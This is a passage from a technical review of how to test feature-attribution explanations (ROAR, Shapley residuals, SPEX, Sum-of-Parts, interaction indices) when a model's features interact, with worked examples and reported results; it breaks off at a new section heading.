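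| Dataset | Random, full retraining | Integrated Gradients, top pixels removed | Integrated Gradients, top pixels kept | Random, final layer only | Integrated Gradients, top pixels kept, final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 32.9% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 19.1% | 31.6% |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% | 15.3% | 36.3% |

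Under ROAR, Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal on MNIST and the small photographs, and about the same on STL10. When Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, Integrated Gradients beat random selection on all three datasets. On MNIST, the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels was far more informative than a random tenth, as expected from the sign issue.

The pattern of missing pixels might also explain the high accuracies. Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Rong and colleagues showing that this pattern can reveal the class, and a retrained network could use it whether the tester keeps or removes the top-ranked pixels. Cai and colleagues also argue that their tests are supported by Integrated Gradients coming first, as they expected from its theory. This is weak support, because the tests are meant to check such expectations.

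Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top features and found that it barely distinguished the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones. They say the squared scores, which avoid the sign issue, made ROAR look better at distinguishing the methods.

Keeping features is a fairer test for the two-column model, because keeping x₁ preserves accuracy and the correct attribution passes. After full retraining, however, keeping x₂ also preserves accuracy, so the wrong attribution passes too. If only the final layer is retrained and the earlier layers ignore x₂, keeping x₂ no longer preserves accuracy, and the test distinguishes the two attributions. This version still fails on some interactions, since a frozen layer that computes AND gives no useful signal when only one of its inputs remains.

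One of their results shows that a low score can be hard to diagnose. They measured the gap between accuracy when keeping the top-ranked pixels and accuracy when removing them, averaged over different amounts of removal. For Integrated Gradients, the gap was 21.5 points on ResNet50 but 3.3 on SwinT, a transformer. They suggest two causes for the lower score. The network's output may hardly change along most of the path from the baseline, so the gradients there carry little information, or interacting features may cancel, as in (x₁ − x₂)², which matches the XOR model when each input is 0 or 1.

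Gradient times input failed in a similar way, which supports the first explanation. The second explanation fits the fact that a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients succeeded, with a gap of 30 points on both networks. Measuring interactions between image regions would test the second explanation directly.

### The collinearity theorem

ROAR takes a ranking from one model and tests it on another. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking can suit all such models when features are collinear, meaning that they are strongly correlated and can substitute for each other. It defines three properties:

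- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This is different from the completeness property that makes attributions add up to the total difference.

The proof needs one condition, called the Rashomon property. For any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives j the larger attribution and another that favors k. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j, and a stable ranking must then put j first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. In the two-column example, the models x₁ and x₂ are enough to prove the theorem. Both are additive, so the conflict doesn't depend on interactions.

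The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For two interchangeable features, retraining with another seed can reverse the order half the time. The paper proposes averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. Averaging leaves interchangeable features tied, so it does not satisfy completeness. It can also misdescribe each individual model, since the average for x₁ and x₂ is (0.5, 0.5), which is not the attribution of either model.

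The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking for one fixed model. Someone testing explanations of a deployed model can therefore ignore stability, as long as the test doesn't retrain the model.

### A test on a language model's internal features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applied attribution to features inside GPT-2 Small. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a list of numbers (32,768 in this case), most of them zero for any given text. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and computed attributions for the probes' outputs. They then increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference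 for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the size of its effect was 0.256 for a linear probe. For a probe with a hidden layer, it was 0.279 with SHAP and 0.278 with Integrated Gradients. The direction of the effect had almost no correlation with the sign of these attributions.

A linear probe has no internal interactions, yet its correlation was about as low as the other probe's. This suggests that interactions inside the probe are unlikely to be the main cause of the low correlations.

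A more obvious cause is that the attributions explain the probe while the effects are measured in GPT-2. An exact explanation of the probe will score poorly if GPT-2 uses other features to choose its next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed used different models deliberately, to test whether the features matter to the language model, but this means a low correlation can't show that SHAP's explanation of the probe is wrong. Poolpol and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over all three classes, which worsened its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475.

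Averaging the attributions over the test sentences probably explains the missing correlation in direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its average value in the test sentences and its average value in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. The sign of the average attribution would then be a poor guide to direction even if GPT-2 used the features exactly as the probe does. The probe's weights alone, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

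The design also doesn't rule out redundancy between features. The linear probe is trained with a penalty on nonzero weights, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Xie and Al-Moubayed note that refitting the probe without a fixed seed changes which weights are zero. The probe may therefore rely on one feature while GPT-2 relies on a near copy. Refitting the probe with several seeds and recalculating the correlations would test this.

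The researchers controlled only partly for unnatural inputs. They compared each change with an unedited reconstruction, so the autoencoder's errors largely cancel out. They also repeated the test with changes confined to the last word position, the only one the attributions describe. This raised the correlation for Integrated Gradients from 0.152 to the reported 0.278, so the wider changes had lowered the score. But increasing a feature that is normally inactive in a sentence can still produce internal activity unlike anything in GPT-2's training. The measurement is also noisy, since deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence moved GPT-2's preference in the expected direction in just 77% of cases.

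The main test cannot detect interactions in GPT-2 because it changes one feature at a time. If either of two features is enough to produce an effect and both are active, increasing one may do nothing, however much GPT-2 relies on the pair. A separate experiment changed groups of features together, but it didn't subtract their individual effects. Changing the same features singly and in pairs, and comparing the effects, would isolate the interactions in GPT-2. Recording the probe's output during those changes would show how much of the low correlation comes from testing a different model.

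## Measuring how far a model is from additive

Comparing single and joint changes works for a few suspected features, but 100 features have 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. To find out whether a removal test can be trusted at all, a tester can start by measuring how well the best possible additive model predicts the scores v(S). This takes less computation, and because it doesn't require an attribution, the tester can do it before running the removal test.

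### A check to run first

The tester first fixes the features, the stand-in and the scale of the score, preferably log-odds, because converting to probabilities can create interactions of its own. The check then has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the features, keeping each feature with probability one half, and record v(S) for each subset.
2. Fit an additive model to these scores by least squares, with a constant and one amount per feature.
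3. Draw fresh subsets and calculate how much of the variance in their scores the fitted model explains: R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the scores).
4. Add a term for every pair of features, fit again and recalculate R² on the same fresh subsets.

An R² of 1 means the model is additive over the subsets tested, and 0 means the fit is no better than always predicting the average score. If adding the pairs to the fit brings R² close to 1, most of the interactions involve two features. If it doesn't, either larger groups interact or the tester has too few runs to estimate the pairs.

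With 20 features, the additive model has 21 coefficients and the model with pairs has 211, so a few thousand runs are plenty. With 100 features, the model with pairs has 5,051. If there are too few runs for the number of coefficients, the fitted model will predict the fresh subsets poorly. For a dozen features or fewer, it is easier to run all the subsets (at most 4,096) than to sample them.

### The fractions for AND, OR and XOR

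For the two-feature AND model, the best additive fit over all four subsets has a constant of −0.25 and gives each feature 0.5:

| Features kept | v(S) | Additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| a | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| b | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the scores is 3/16, so the fit explains 2/3 of the variance. The OR model gives the same fraction. For XOR, the best fit is 0.5 for every subset, which explains none of the variance. For the review "not bad", the additive fit explains 36% of the variance. With two features, the average squared error is always the squared interaction divided by 16.

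Larger models are easier to handle if we write v(S) as a constant plus one *parity term* for each nonempty set of features. Each parity term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the set's members are present in S. The terms are uncorrelated over all subsets S, so each term's share of the variance is proportional to its squared size. An additive model has nonzero terms only for single features.

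An AND of d features has 2^d − 1 parity terms, all the same size, and d of them involve a single feature. The additive fit therefore explains d/(2^d − 1) of the variance, which is 2/3 for two features and 3/7 for three. Adding pairwise terms raises the fraction for three features to 6/7. For ten features, the additive fit explains 1% of the variance, and adding pairwise terms raises that to 5%. The fractions are the same for an OR. An XOR of any number of features has a single parity term, which involves all of them.

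Since AND and OR have identical fractions, the tester can't use R² to tell conjunction from redundancy and has to look at the signs of the interactions. But R² can reveal some problems that a correlation misses. In the earlier example of three features with a 10-point bonus, the attribution (1, 2, 3) correlates perfectly with the falls for sets of one size, but an additive fit over all subsets explains only 72% of the variance.

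Random subsets can also miss an interaction entirely. If a model computes the AND of 20 features, a random subset includes all 20 only about once in a million draws, so every recorded score would probably be 0. The tester should check that the fitted model also predicts the score of the full input.

### Shapley residuals

R² is one number for the whole input. To find out which features interact, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, measure how far each feature's contributions are from being independent of the others. One of their examples is a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, with missing values averaged over other rows of the data, the scores are:

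- 0.24 with neither feature known
- 0.40 with only the light level known
- 0.25 with only the hour known
- 0.01 with both known

Learning the light level raises the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The light level's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.04, which makes it look unimportant.

To calculate the residual for light, one lists every step that adds a feature to a subset. Steps that add light get its contribution, and steps that add the hour get zero. One then looks for a new set of scores, one per subset, whose differences match this list as closely as possible by least squares. An exact match is impossible here. Adding light first gives a total of 0.16 and adding the hour first gives −0.24, but both routes end with the same two features present. The mismatch of 0.40 is the size of the interaction, and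 the least-squares fit spreads it evenly over the four steps:

| Step | Light's contribution | Closest fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add light, hour unknown | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Add light, hour known | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Add hour, light unknown | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Add hour, light known | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

By either route, the total change in the fitted scores is the Shapley value, −0.04. The last column gives the residual, which has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 0.20. That is 69% of the length of light's own contributions, which is 0.29. A reader who saw this next to the Shapley value would know that −0.04 averages two large opposing effects.

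Residuals can also show which features interact. For the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, all three features have a Shapley value of 1 and an additive fit explains 75% of the variance. The residual is zero for x₁ but not for x₂ or x₃. The residuals of x₂ and x₃ sum to zero, which means that these two features interact only with each other.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) note in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* that residuals, like v(S), can reflect correlation in the data if the stand-in values depend on the features still present. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ has a residual of length 2α for each feature at the input (1, 1), where α is the correlation between the features. To test the model itself, a tester should therefore use stand-in values that don't depend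 on the other features.

Computing exact residuals requires v(S) for every subset of features, so it is practical only for up to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues intend the residuals as a warning to accompany Shapley values, but leave open whether people would understand the warning or make better decisions because of it.

### Searching hundreds of features with SPEX

For longer inputs, running the model on every subset is impossible, and even fitting every pair takes a lot of compute. SPEX, the search method that found the four-way "trolley" interaction, avoids listing the candidates by relying on sparsity, meaning that only a few parity terms are large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption, reporting that only a small fraction of the interactions it measured in language models were large and most were close to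 zero.

Kang and colleagues choose the subsets so that the parity terms fall into 256 bins. They compute each bin's total from the model's scores. Because few terms are large, many bins contain only one large term. To find which features that term involves, they repeat the runs with some features switched, so that features that were present are removed and features that were removed are present. A term changes sign if an odd number of its features were switched. For example, switching only feature 2 changes the sign of the term for features 2 and 5, but switching both leaves it unchanged. The pattern of sign changes over many switches identifies the term's features.

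Smaller terms in the same bin can corrupt some of the signs. Kang and colleagues therefore take the switches from an error-correcting code, a method for recovering a digital message despite transmission errors. The search subtracts each term it finds from the bin totals and repeats, since the subtraction may leave another large term alone in its bin. It uses three different assignments of terms to bins, and its settings suit sets of up to about five features. The search needs about 31,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features and about 43,000 for one with 1,000.

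The experiments covered three tasks. DistilBERT classified 160 film reviews, with words as features and the raw output (logit) for "positive" as the score. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, with sentences as features. It also answered 100 from DROP, where questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a paragraph, with words as features. For both question sets, the score measured how likely the model was to reproduce its original answer.

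Kang and colleagues define faithfulness as R² on 10,000 random subsets, averaged over inputs, which is the same measure as in the check above. One of their comparison methods is an additive fit to random subsets, whose coefficients are known as Banzhaf values. A Banzhaf value averages a feature's contribution equally over all subsets of the other features. These are some of the results:

| Task | Number of features | Additive fit | With pairs | SPEX |
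|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not run | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.44 | not run | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | not run | 0.63 |

On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, the additive fit explained 38% of the variance, so even the best set of one score per sentence would miss most of it. Including interactions between pairs of sentences raised the share explained to 63%, groups of three raised it to 77%, and groups of four to 84%. Across all the input groups tested, SPEX's lead over the additive fit ranged from 0.04 to 0.49.

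These leads understate the interactions on long inputs. For the longest reviews, the tester fits at most about 2,000 coefficients to 43,000 scores, so the additive fit should be well estimated. The classifier is deterministic, so most of the 41% of the variance that this fit leaves unexplained must come from interactions. SPEX recovered only 12 percentage points of it. Some of these interactions may arise because replacing half of the words with an unknown-word token makes the input very unnatural.

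SHAP scored below zero in most groups and fell to −17.31 on the longest reviews, predicting much worse than always guessing the average. The additive fit explained 59% of the same variance, so SHAP's low score isn't evidence that the reviews are hard to explain additively. SHAP gives extra weight to very small and very large subsets, while the test uses subsets of about half the features. Errors in estimating the Shapley values may also have lowered the score.

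Kang and colleagues also checked SPEX against the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. SPEX recovered more of them than two methods that list every interaction of up to three sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts the improvement in faithfulness but questions this comparison, because the annotations don't show how the marked sentences combine. They would look the same whether a model used three marked sentences together or separately.

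### ProxySPEX and its follow-up

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses another regularity, which is that the subsets of a large interaction tend to have large terms too. If the term for features 1, 2 and 3 is among the largest, the terms for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3) usually are as well. On 20 samples from a review task and an image-caption task, more than 80% of the subsets made by removing one feature from a top interaction also had terms among the largest.

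A model can show this hierarchy even if its features have no effect until all of them are present. For example, a three-feature AND has only one interaction if we define an interaction as v(S) minus the effects of smaller subsets, but it has seven equally large parity terms, so it looks perfectly hierarchical.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random subsets and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the scores. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An exact formula then converts the trees into parity terms, and about 200 of these terms keep nearly all of the accuracy. An input with 100 features needs about 5,300 runs at the largest setting Butler and colleagues tested.

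The ProxySPEX paper tested its method on reviews, on the question sets HotpotQA and DROP, and on photographs paired with captions. For the captioned photographs, the features were image patches and words, and the model was CLIP, which matches images to text. For the question sets, the language models were from the Llama 3 family, although the paper's main text and appendix name different sizes. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than LASSO, a regression that gives each feature one weight and sets many weights to zero. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. If extra runs no longer improve an additive fit, the problem is the additive form and not a shortage of data.

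The same approach works for parts of a model. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features. Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens. They switched off random subsets of these heads and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. Interactions accounted for a much larger share of the variance in later layers than in early ones, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

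The trees did poorly on an artificial function made only of ten parity terms, each over five features. A tree splits on one feature at a time, but in a parity term, of which XOR is the simplest case, no single feature improves the prediction, so there is no basis for choosing the right feature first. If both the trees and the additive fit have a low R², the model may still have strong interactions that the trees missed.

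A follow-up, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but calculates the desired interaction values directly from them. ProxySPEX first discards the smallest parity terms, keeping enough to account for 95% of the total squared size. Keeping more terms brings its results closer to ProxySHAP's but takes much more computation. Both methods depend on how well the trees predict the original model, so a tester should report the trees' R² alongside the interactions.

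### A lower bound on the total error

*Sum-of-Parts* examines the same limitation theoretically, by studying how small any attribution's total error over all subsets can be. The deletion error on a set S is the absolute difference between the sum of its attributions and D(S), the fall in the score when S is removed. The insertion error is the absolute difference between that sum and v(S) − v(none), the rise in the score when S is added to the baseline.

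Finding the attribution with the smallest total is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The paper's theorems give a lower bound on the total for two kinds of model, using the program's dual, a companion problem whose solutions can never exceed the true minimum. The researchers computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features and found that exponential curves fitted them well. The theorems don't prove exponential growth, which the appendix states as a conjecture. The paper describes the features as correlated, but the calculation measures interaction, since it involves no data.

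We can confirm the growth by hand for deletion from an AND model. The features are interchangeable, so at least one best attribution gives them all the same amount. When the number of features d is even, giving each feature 2/d achieves the lowest total error, which is the number of ways to choose half of the features, minus 1. For 20 features this is 184,755, close to the value on the paper's fitted curve.

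But the total covers 2^d subsets, and their number grows faster than the error:

| Features | Subsets | Lowest total error | Average error | Mean squared error with 2/d each | Error on a single removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The mean squared error is close to 1/d for large d. Most subsets contain about half of the features, so their attributions add up to about 1, which matches the actual fall in the score. Removing a single feature also lowers the score by 1, but its attribution predicts a fall of only 2/d. With 20 features, only 20 of the million or so removals involve a single feature, so these large errors hardly affect the average, even though they are the ones that matter to someone who wants to know the effect of deleting one word.

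Insertion gives a very different result for the same AND model. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that attributing zero to every feature gives a total insertion error of at most 1. The model outputs 0 on every incomplete subset of features, so this attribution is wrong only on the full input, which is the input it is meant to explain.

The paper gets an insertion bound that grows with the number of features, d, by using the sum of two ANDs that share a third of their features. If every feature is given a score of zero, the total error is 2 × 2^(d/3), or 128 for 18 features, but the average over the 262,144 subsets is only 0.0005. So the growth in the total doesn't support the paper's conclusion that models with one term per feature are "fundamentally incapable" of handling high-dimensional data. Giving one score to each interacting group reduces both totals to zero in these examples.

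### Stating which subsets were used

A single figure for a model's distance from additivity means little without the error measure and the subsets used to compute it. For deletion from the 20-feature AND, the smallest possible total error is very large, but the mean squared error is small. An additive fit with a free constant has an even smaller mean squared error, about one in a million, because the scores hardly vary. Yet its R² is only 0.002%, so it explains almost none of the variation there is.

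The choice of subsets can change R² from almost nothing to almost perfect. For a ten-feature AND, the best additive fit explains the following shares of the variance:

| Chance of keeping each feature | Features removed, on average | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1% |
| 80% | 2 | 30% |
| 90% | 1 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 96% |

As with infidelity, a test that mostly removes one feature at a time hides the interaction. The fit in the last row still predicts a fall of about 1.8 when two features are removed together, but the actual fall is 1.

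R² measured on inputs with half their features removed may therefore be a poor guide to how additive the model is when a test removes only a few. Before measuring comprehensiveness with the top fifth of the features removed, a tester could run the additive check with each feature kept with a probability of 80%. For sufficiency with only the top fifth kept, the probability would be 20%. The tester should report this probability, the value used to replace removed features, and the scale of the score alongside R².

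## Explaining with groups and interactions, and what to report

On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, the best additive fit explained only 38% of the variance in v(S). With a result like that, a tester can score groups of features, score interactions, or keep the single-feature scores and make weaker claims about them. Scores for overlapping groups need a different test, because ranked removal works on a list of single features.

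### Groups that match the model's terms

The simplest remedy is to treat several features as one. In the model 0.6 × (a OR b) + 0.4c, a tester can always remove a and b together. The model is then additive: the pair contributes 0.6 and c contributes 0.4. But the explanation no longer covers removing a alone, which has no effect while b is present.

Units like these can't overlap, but one word may take part in several interactions. *Sum-of-Parts* therefore allows overlapping groups, each with its own amount, and uses two rules to predict the model's score:

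- When only the features in S are present, the predicted rise above the baseline is the sum of the amounts of all groups that lie entirely inside S.
- When the tester removes the features in S, the predicted fall is the sum of the amounts of all groups with at least one member in S.

The insertion and deletion errors are the gaps between these predictions and the measured changes.

For a polynomial with a baseline of zeros, the right groups are the sets of features that the model multiplies together. For example, for 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), the group {1, 2} gets 2 and the group {2, 3} gets 3. Keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves the first product, so the score is 2. Removing feature 2 sets both products to zero, so the score falls by 5, the total for the two groups that contain it. Both rules are exact for every subset because a product keeps its full value when all its factors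 are present and becomes zero when any of them is removed. The paper proves that if the products use m different sets of features, m groups are enough to bring both errors to zero.

The theorem does not limit m. If we code presence as 1 and absence as 0, any v(S) is a polynomial of this kind plus a constant, and the amount for each group is its interaction. An AND of ten features needs only one group, but an OR of ten features needs 1,023, because a OR b equals a + b − ab and each further feature roughly doubles the number of terms. A list of groups can therefore always reach zero error, but it may be as long as the table of scores it replaces.

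### How Sum-of-Parts learns its groups

The method that the paper introduces, also called Sum-of-Parts, converts a trained model into one that adds up predictions from groups. It works in three steps:

1. An attention module scores the input's features several times over and forms a group from the top 20% each time, giving up to 20 groups.
2. The original model, which stays frozen, makes a separate prediction from each group with the other features masked.
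3. A second module gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum.

Training uses only the correct answers, so nobody has to mark the groups by hand.

The researchers compared Sum-of-Parts with 14 other methods. Most of these took an existing explanation, kept the 20% of features it scored highest and ran the original model on those alone:

| Task | Original model | Sum-of-Parts | Best other method |
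|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet-S), error rate | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% (SHAP) |
| Cosmology maps, mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 (SHAP) |
| Questions about passages (MultiRC), error rate | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% (RISE) |

Sum-of-Parts was the best or joint best on every task, but it made nearly three times as many errors as the original model on photographs. The increase in errors was much smaller on text. Most of the benefit came from the first few groups. On photographs, accuracy stopped improving after five groups, and using two instead of five raised the error rate by 6 percentage points.

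The paper calls the explanation faithful by construction, because the prediction is the weighted sum. That is true of the converted model, but the error rates imply that it disagrees with the original model on at least 17% of the photographs. On those photographs, the groups can't explain the original model's answer. The original network also processes each group, so features within a group can interact in ways the explanation doesn't show.

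A group's contributions also don't predict what happens when someone deletes the group from the input, because the attention module would choose new groups from what remains and their weights would change. Sum-of-Parts scored well on the usual curves for photographs, with 0.930 on insertion and 0.109 on deletion, compared to 0.878 and 0.421 for the SHAP version. But these scores are for different models, which may have different best and worst possible values.

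### Scoring interactions

An interaction index scores every set of features up to a chosen size, called its order. At order 2, it scores single features and pairs. The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices both generalise the Shapley value, and in each, the scores add up to v(all features) − v(none). They differ in how they handle interactions among more features than the chosen order.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define the order-2 score of a single feature as its effect when added to the baseline by itself. For a pair, one puts all the features in a random order and takes the set T of features that come before both members. The pair's interaction with T already present is

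v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

and its score is the average of this quantity over all orders. Larger interactions go entirely to the pairs, and single features get no share of them.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead fits the scores to predict v(S) for each subset S of the features, where the prediction is the sum of the scores of all the sets inside S. The fit is a least-squares regression with the Shapley weights, and it must match v(none) and v(all features) exactly. At order 1, the solution is the Shapley value.

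With only two features, order 2 covers every possible interaction, so the two indices agree. For AND, both give 0 to each feature and 1 to the pair. For OR, both give 1 to each feature and −1 to the pair. Either index therefore distinguishes AND from OR, which have the same Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5).

The indices differ once there is a three-way interaction that order 2 can't express:

| Model and index | Each feature | Each pair | Prediction, one kept | Prediction, two kept | Prediction, all kept |
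|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of three, Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| AND of three, Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| OR of three, Shapley-Taylor | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| OR of three, Faith-Shap | 5/6 | −1/2 | 5/6 | 7/6 | 1 |

The correct predictions are 0, 0 and 1 for AND, and 1 in every column for OR. Shapley-Taylor is exact when one feature is present and off by 1/3 when two are. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 in both cases, so its total squared error over all subsets is 1/6, half of Shapley-Taylor's 1/3. Shapley values alone have a total squared error of 5/3 on either model, so adding pairs greatly reduces the error with both indices.

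But Faith-Shap scores are harder to interpret individually. Each feature of the three-way AND gets a score of −1/6, although adding it never lowers the model's output, so the score only makes sense as part of the whole fit. A single feature's Shapley-Taylor score is easier to interpret because it is the feature's effect on an otherwise empty input, but that effect may be of little use in explaining the actual input.

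Tsai and colleagues show how badly this can go with an example of 11 workers. A lone worker produces nothing. A larger team produces 1 unit per worker, minus 0.2 for every pair of workers, since some pairs don't cooperate. All 11 together produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor then gives 0 to every worker and every pair, although most teams produce something. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to generate the scores. If the loss per pair is 0.1 instead, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1, which has the wrong sign.

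On real text, scores for pairs of words can show effects that scores for single words would miss. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT classifier's predictions from the opening sentences of film reviews. In one positive review, the largest interaction was +0.818, between "Never" and "forgot", neither of which is praise on its own. In a negative review, "only" and "good" had an interaction of −0.375.

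### The cost of a higher order

For 100 features, adding groups of three to single features and pairs raises the number of scores from 5,050 to 166,750. Computing either index exactly generally requires v(S) for every subset, so for all but short inputs, testers have to estimate the scores from samples.

Tsai and colleagues counted the model runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. On 15-word review excerpts, Faith-Shap took about 890 runs and Shapley-Taylor about 2,780. On a bank's marketing data with 17 columns, Faith-Shap again took about 890 and Shapley-Taylor about 7,370. Part of Faith-Shap's advantage may come from the estimation methods, because they estimated Faith-Shap with a regression that favours few nonzero interactions and Shapley-Taylor with random orderings.

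Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) compared estimators on 100 benchmark tasks using *shapiq*, a software package for computing these indices, and found that no estimator was best on every task. Regression-based estimators did best at explaining individual predictions, which supports using them for the tests discussed here.

Other methods use derivatives instead of subsets. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends Integrated Gradients to interactions. *H-Sets* (2026) uses second derivatives to search for sets of interacting features in image classifiers.

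### Keeping one score per feature

Some uses require a single number per feature, and an explanation can still give one if it states which removals the number describes. For example, "deleting this word alone lowers the log-odds by 0.4" and "this word changes the log-odds by 0.4 on average, over all orders of adding the words" are each either true or false, whether or not the words interact. Neither statement gives the effect of deleting two words.

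An explanation that makes a limited claim should be tested only on that claim. If it describes the effects of deleting single features, the tester can repeat the deletions with a different replacement value. If it describes average effects over feature orderings, the tester can check the estimate's accuracy by sampling more orderings. Joint removals should not count against either claim, but the tester should report the additive fit beside the scores to warn against summing them.

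### Predicting unseen subsets

Ranked removal doesn't work well for overlapping groups. In the model 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂x₃, the top group is {2, 3}, with an amount of 3. Removing its members also eliminates the product x₁x₂, so the score falls by 5 instead of 3. Removing {1, 2} first would also lower the score by 5, so the test can't distinguish the two rankings at the first step.

A better test measures how well each explanation predicts v(S). The tester draws subsets that were not used to produce the explanation, adds up the scores that apply to each subset, and calculates the R² of these sums against v(S). This puts single features, groups and interactions on the same scale. The subsets must be new because an explanation with thousands of pair scores can fit the subsets used to produce it by chance.

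The model 0.6 × (a OR b) + 0.4c is small enough to use all eight subsets:

| Explanation | Numbers used | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 3 | 58% |
| Best additive fit: the same amounts plus a constant of 0.15 | 4 | 79% |
| Interactions: 0.6 for a, 0.6 for b, 0.4 for c, −0.6 for a with b | 4 | 100% |

The interaction list has the same number of coefficients as the additive fit. Treating a and b as one unit needs only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.4, and is also exact, but only on the four subsets where a and b are both present or both absent.

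A test of Sum-of-Parts should predict the converted model's scores. The tester would keep the groups and weights chosen for the full input, use them to predict the effect of removing some features, and compare the prediction with the converted model's output on the altered input. This would measure how much choosing new groups for the altered input matters.

### Testing additive explainers against known models

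Good predictions show that an explanation matches the model's behaviour on the sampled subsets. Testers can also build a model from a known formula and check whether an explanation method recovers that formula.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms that use one or more features. The true explanation is the value of each term. Since a term such as x₂x₃ has no separate true score for x₂ and x₃, they compared the sum of the explainer's scores for the two features with the term's value. When terms shared features, they grouped those terms and compared totals for the group.

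For all five methods tested, including SHAP and LIME, the error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best. On models trained on three real tabular datasets, its average cosine distance from the truth (0 means the same direction) was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

This design can't show that single-feature scores are unable to represent models with interactions, because it ignores how an explainer divides an interaction within a set. Exact Shapley values would pass the test perfectly when missing features take values from the background data regardless of which features remain. Terms that share no features don't affect each other's Shapley values, so the scores for each set add up to that set's own contribution, measured from its average. SHAP's errors must therefore come mostly from estimation.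 Even when an explainer gets every total right, its scores may not show that two features interact.

### Testing interaction methods on formal languages

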